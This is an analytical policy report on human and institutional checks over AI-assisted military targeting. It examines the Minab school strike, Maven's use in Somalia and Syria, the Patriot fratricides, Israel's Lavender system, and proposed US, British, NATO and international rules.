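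Those requirements work better for a drone than for a target list. An operator can stop a drone in flight, but stopping Maven after it has left a school out of a summary would not correct the summary. Just Security also points out that the proposals do not specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. A staff could approve 5,000 cases a day, with six minutes for each, and still meet a requirement for human approval. None of the Senate bills systematically requires a pre-deployment assessment of how an AI system might harm civilians, or an investigation afterwards.

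An earlier proposal from Senator Elissa Slotkin would have allowed the secretary to waive a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if they made errors no more often than trained people. The Senate committee kept the ban but dropped the waiver. The committee also gave DOD's operational test office an important role in checking these systems, although that office has lost much of its staff and DOD's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

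By 8 December 2026, the House had a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill was not yet law, but it refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The June provisions show what each committee wanted, and they will bind DOD only if they remain in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

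#### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, a House body held a hearing on military AI, including its use in targeting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress human approval might not be enough to keep people in control. Their testimony agrees with much of the evidence on rushed or late reviews, but it was not new evidence from inside DOD.

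The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body that cannot write legislation, listed five witnesses for its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None was a serving defence official, so nobody there could answer for how DOD had used AI in Iran.

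Officials had appeared before more powerful committees that spring. In April, Hegseth told senators that the United States had to "stay ahead" in AI, while some Democrats worried about missing guardrails (Good Morning America, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026). In May, DOD's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, submitted a statement to a House armed services subcommittee (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). A hearing would be more useful if lawmakers questioned officials and independent experts together and reviewed error rates and logs in a closed session.

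### British, NATO and international rules

Britain and NATO have rules that cover AI more broadly than Directive 3000.09 does. The table compares them with the US and international rules.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Who verifies it? | Does it cover decision support? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Yes, in armed conflict | Armed forces first, then any court with jurisdiction | Yes, through the people who act on it |
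| Article 36 | Yes, for parties to the Protocol | Each state, often in secret | Disputed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within DOD, though DOD can change or waive it | DOD | Usually not, unless it is part of a weapon |
| Section 1533 of the 2026 US law | Yes, for DOD | DOD, with oversight by Congress | Yes |
| British rules on dependable AI | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence | Mainly the ministry | Yes |
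| NATO's principles | Politically, not legally | Mainly each ally | Yes |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Nobody independent | Yes |

The British Ministry of Defence published its rules for AI in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They apply to AI in general and throughout a system's life, so the ministry cannot avoid them by calling a tool "decision support". They put into practice five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The rules are a better starting point than the American directive because their scope depends on the risk to people rather than on whether the software fires a weapon. But the ministry still mostly checks its own compliance, and an injured civilian has no obvious way to enforce an internal rule.

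NATO adopted six principles for using AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. A NATO review board is working to turn the principles into practical standards, but it cannot inspect an ally's headquarters.

Outside NATO, the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, explicitly covers decision-support systems. It calls for senior review of high-consequence uses, trained operators and testing throughout a system's life. Dozens of states have endorsed it, but it creates no legal duties or inspections. A summit in Spain in February 2026 produced another non-binding declaration. Only about a third of attending countries signed it, and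 the United States and China did not.

United Nations talks in Geneva have concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons. A treaty on those weapons could ban a drone that chooses its own targets but still let a headquarters approve thousands of software recommendations a day. Limits on those approvals would also be difficult to verify, because an inspector can count missile launchers but cannot tell from outside a headquarters how long its staff spend on each target. States could start by agreeing to keep comparable logs of AI-assisted strikes and to give them to an independent inquiry when civilians die.

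## What recent operations show about the checks

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 people killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and the local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156 in April.

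US forces were using the Maven Smart System during the campaign, so critics soon blamed AI. DOD had not published its inquiry by late September, and most public information about the American side comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Their accounts largely agree on how the building stayed on a target list but differ on how much AI contributed.

### How a school stayed on a target list

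The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall appears between the school and the base at some point from 2013 to 2016. Reuters found that the school had been online for years, with dozens of photos of its pupils, and that a local business directory listed it.

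Bloomberg published the fullest account of the American side in September, citing officials familiar with DOD's inquiry; *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises it. US databases still identified the location as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some intelligence analysts had noticed the new walls, separate entrances and playground, but nobody entered the changes in the main targeting database. The officials described a chain of failures, including outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

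An analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, according to press reports that 25 Democratic senators summarised in a July letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The analyst made the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the record.

According to a New York Times report quoted by Airwars, officers at Central Command then created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*).

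A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. The staff had begun sending children home because the war had started, but many parents had not yet arrived. The missiles hit too close together for anyone to have used the result of the first to stop the second.

An independent mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council published its findings on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press story. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable". *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article from the activist outlet YAC News that quotes the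 mission at greater length, reports that the mission also found the school building was the "intended point of impact".

That finding is compatible with American officials' description of the strike as a mistake. The missiles hit the building the staff had aimed at, but the staff were wrong about what it was. The mission worked from interviews, images, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements, which can establish what hit the school but not what each American officer knew. The mission is also not a court, and a criminal conviction would need stronger proof than "reasonable grounds".

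### Which checks failed

| Check | What happened to it | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data upkeep | Weakened: an analyst noticed the change, but the targeting database stayed the same | Press reports cited by the senators |
| Independent verification | Unknown: no public account shows whether anyone compared old and new images before the strike | Former officials' description of the usual procedure |
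| Human approval | Bypassed in part: commanders approved the strike despite warnings | CNN's sources |
| Civilian-harm staff | Weakened by cuts, but their part in this case is unknown | Bloomberg's sources |
| Later accountability | Weakened: the inquiry is unpublished and commanders did not order a standard review | CNN's sources and members of Congress |

The 2019 analyst did the difficult part of *data upkeep* by recognising the school, but had no useful place to send the remark. DIA runs both the older targeting database and its replacement, which is behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of the agency's analysts, according to The Decoder. Connecting the two tools would have helped, as would a rule that anyone who doubts a target's identity must report the doubt to the record's owner and get an answer.

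*Independent verification* should have provided a second chance to catch the error. Former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that reviewers normally check planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A reviewer with an outdated record and no older image for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the target. Such a review repeats the database's error, as do several reviewers who all read the same faulty entry.

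Lack of time is a poor excuse for failing to check a fixed site. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare an old image with a new one and search online for the address, checking 1,000 prepared targets would take 250 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 21 analysts. US forces had planned against these targets for months and sometimes years. In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that they still did not know why the staff had used old information or who had failed to verify it.

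At the *human approval* stage, people remained in control and appear to have chosen to proceed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. If so, commanders overrode useful warnings from the software, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

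They may have had a reason to discount the alerts. If a large share of the records were old, the warning would have appeared on too many targets to help anyone choose between them. The public accounts don't give that share. A better design would hold any target with a stale record until someone had checked it, and log the name of any commander who released it unchecked. In US system-safety terms, this would replace a warning with a safety device.

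DOD built up its civilian-harm staff under a 2022 plan that called for specialists in the commands and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but it has since cut the resources for this work. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, reports that Bloomberg's sources named staffing cuts among the causes of the strike.

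The cuts probably made the mistake harder to catch, but they can't fully explain it. The record was already wrong when the analyst wrote the 2019 note, long before the cuts. No public account shows whether a civilian-harm specialist would have reviewed this target under the earlier arrangements. A specialist could have searched public sources for schools near the base, and would have had a clear duty to object. But someone who checked only the expected harm around the target, and accepted the database's description of the target itself, would have missed the school.

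### The unpublished inquiry

DOD completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and they indicated that the United States had probably hit the school, Cohen's sources said. By early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts would normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

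A general from outside Central Command led a separate inquiry and submitted findings in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He testified that the incident "correlated" with a US strike but did not accept responsibility, and he described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base.

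One US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the missing third stage, because people who had no part in the strike needed to investigate it. The official said the inquiry then took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Keeping an inquiry into fault separate from the agency whose data were wrong makes sense, but it does not explain why Central Command restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, as Cohen's sources alleged. Commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the lessons immediately.

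The sources suspected another motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment undermined President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. If analysts think an unwelcome damage assessment could end a career, they may delay the next one or keep it vague. This is the sources' interpretation, and DOD told CNN only that the investigation was continuing.

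The senators asked to receive the complete inquiry, an unclassified version and a plan to prevent similar errors by 20 July. That month Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a "conclusive report". In October, Airwars still listed the US position as "under investigation" and showed that the US had conceded no civilian deaths. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch had argued in March that, based on the preliminary findings, the strike broke the laws of war and was more than a "blameless mistake". Without the full inquiry, the public can't tell whether the people responsible broke the rules or followed rules that were inadequate.

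### Did AI cause the error?

AI almost certainly did not create the original mistake. The wall went up between 2013 and 2016, before Project Maven began in 2017. People failed to update the record, and staff then prepared the site as a *deliberate target*, one selected and studied in advance. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for the deaths and said the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets.

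The same kind of error has happened without modern AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners got the location of a Yugoslav supply office wrong. The databases meant to prevent such a strike did not contain the embassy's current address. The commentary *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* argues that the Minab building was probably on a list attached to an old war plan, and that AI is not to blame for its inclusion.

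The officials Bloomberg cited nevertheless listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes. They and Albergotti's sources could both be right. People might have chosen the target years earlier, and staff might then have relied on Maven to move it through the final steps so quickly that nobody reviewed the file again. This is plausible, but no published evidence confirms it. Erfan's headline that DOD "blames AI" is overstated, because the officials also named old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts.

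Without AI, the base would probably still have been on an early strike list, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a top target of the campaign. A slower process would not have corrected the database by itself, but it might have left more time to act on the age warnings, and a smaller first-day list would have needed fewer checks. Speed therefore seems more likely to have helped the old error survive than to have caused it.

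AI does cause errors of a different kind, such as misidentifying objects. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they are a poor guide to the current software. They also have little bearing on Minab, because even a detector that labeled every building correctly might not have changed the database entry.

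AI might not have prevented the strike either. Albergotti correctly argues that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and software can do both faster than people. But US forces already had software that could compare images, and the staff had already received warnings. Such software helps only if someone orders the comparison and waits for the result, and it is unclear whether anyone did so before this strike.

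Investigators could settle much of this with logs showing whether Maven recommended or ranked the building, whether a language model summarised its file, whether the age warning appeared in that summary, and how long each reviewer spent on it. None of that information is public.

### Central Command's reforms

After the strike, Central Command, DOD's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

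These changes address the right problem, but the value of the new check depends on which sources the software uses. Comparing the database with a recent image, a map service and a business directory adds evidence that doesn't share the database's mistakes. If the software mostly rereads the military's own files, it will tend to confirm them, including their mistakes. The use of more public information suggests that the software will draw on outside sources, though a force also has to expect an enemy to plant false information online, for example by labeling a missile depot as a school.

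The check is less independent in other ways. The platform that helps staff strike quickly now also helps decide whether a target is sound, and the same company builds both functions. A fault in the platform could affect both the nomination of a target and its verification. The officers who use the check also work for the command that wants the targets. A separate team could test the check by entering known schools and clinics into the system under old military labels and counting how many the software flags.

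Even a good tool of this kind produces mostly false alarms, because few planned targets are really schools. Suppose 5 sites on a list of 1,000 are civilian, and the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the valid targets. It will miss one civilian site and flag the other 4, along with about 100 valid targets, so only one flag in 26 will be correct. At half an hour each, rechecking all 104 would take 52 hours of staff time, which is manageable. But a commander in a hurry may notice that most of the flags are false and start to dismiss them, as commanders reportedly dismissed the age warnings in February.

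Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself. This limit is sensible because a wrong automatic correction could spread to every system that uses them. But it also means that an analyst could again recognise a school in one system while another still lists a naval base. Unless someone is required to update the authoritative record before closing the flag, a different headquarters could later put the same building on its target list.

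### Early Maven in Somalia and Syria

One strike can't show whether AI generally makes targeting safer or more dangerous for civilians. Airwars looked for broader evidence in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published with The Intercept on 18 November, reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. Developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars such as Afghanistan.

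A rise in harm after Maven's arrival is weak evidence that Maven caused it. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and strikes became more frequent. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each is carried out as carefully as before. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare the harm per strike with and without Maven, under the same rules and in similar places. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified, and researchers would need that kind of information for Somalia too.

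The finding that AI did not visibly reduce harm is also limited, because a moderate improvement could go unnoticed if civilian deaths are few and hard to confirm. US Africa Command, which is responsible for operations in Somalia, has generally confirmed far fewer civilian deaths there than Airwars has counted, so the two start from different data. The study still gives reason to question the assumption that better detection must have protected Somali civilians, since nobody has published evidence that it did.

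Shabibi also describes a case in which AI may have identified an object correctly and people may have misinterpreted it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm.

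The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm, and DOD never released the results of a second review. If his account is correct, the software worked as intended and detected a vehicle. If nobody had noticed it, the men would probably have driven home. Better detection gives commanders more decisions to make, and in this case a commander had to make one at night with very little time to find out who the men were.

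### The Patriot incidents and Israel's systems in Gaza

In Minab the staff had plenty of time but bad data, while the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 had fresh data but almost no time. On 23 March, a Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery lacked full communications with its headquarters, and its crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

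Automation contributed directly to this error. The board also criticised the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only the threats Iraq had. More time would have helped the crew, and so would narrower criteria chosen before the war. A US Defense Science Board task force later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot deployments. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

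Israel's campaign in Gaza raises the separate question of whether commanders knowingly accepted a high error rate. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks individual people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a single day.

In 2024, +972 Magazine reported testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred names found it about 90% accurate. Reviewers often confirmed little more than that the target was male. If the 90% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this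 estimate is not a count of wrongful attacks.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and says analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement without logs of how long reviewers spent on each name and how often they rejected one. If the officers are right, better error detection would not have been enough, because their superiors had already seen an error rate and judged it acceptable. In that case, the most important check was the authority to accept that risk, and no one represented the people on the list when that decision was made.

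### Evidence that automation prevented harm

The same Patriot system also protected people. According to the Defense Science Board task force, it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth was probably successful. A crew working entirely by hand could hardly have done as well. The record supports automatic defence against fast missiles, with tighter limits on what the software may classify as a missile.

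There is much less evidence that targeting software has prevented harm. The combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly recorded that the approaching aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew took it for a descending F-14 fighter and shot down an airliner. The warnings before Minab were apparently correct as well. In both cases, software provided information that could have saved civilians, but people did not act on it. These cases show that a force benefits from correct automated information only if its procedures make people stop and look at it.

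Public records also make AI hard to judge. They capture a strike on a school, which leaves wreckage, witnesses and graves, but not an analyst's decision to remove a school from a target list because software flagged it. DOD has not published a count of such removals, so it is unclear whether Maven has prevented several disasters since the reforms or none. Without naming any sites, DOD could report each quarter how many planned targets the new checks flagged, how many of them staff rechecked and how many staff removed. Independent testers could add the number of planted errors that the system missed.
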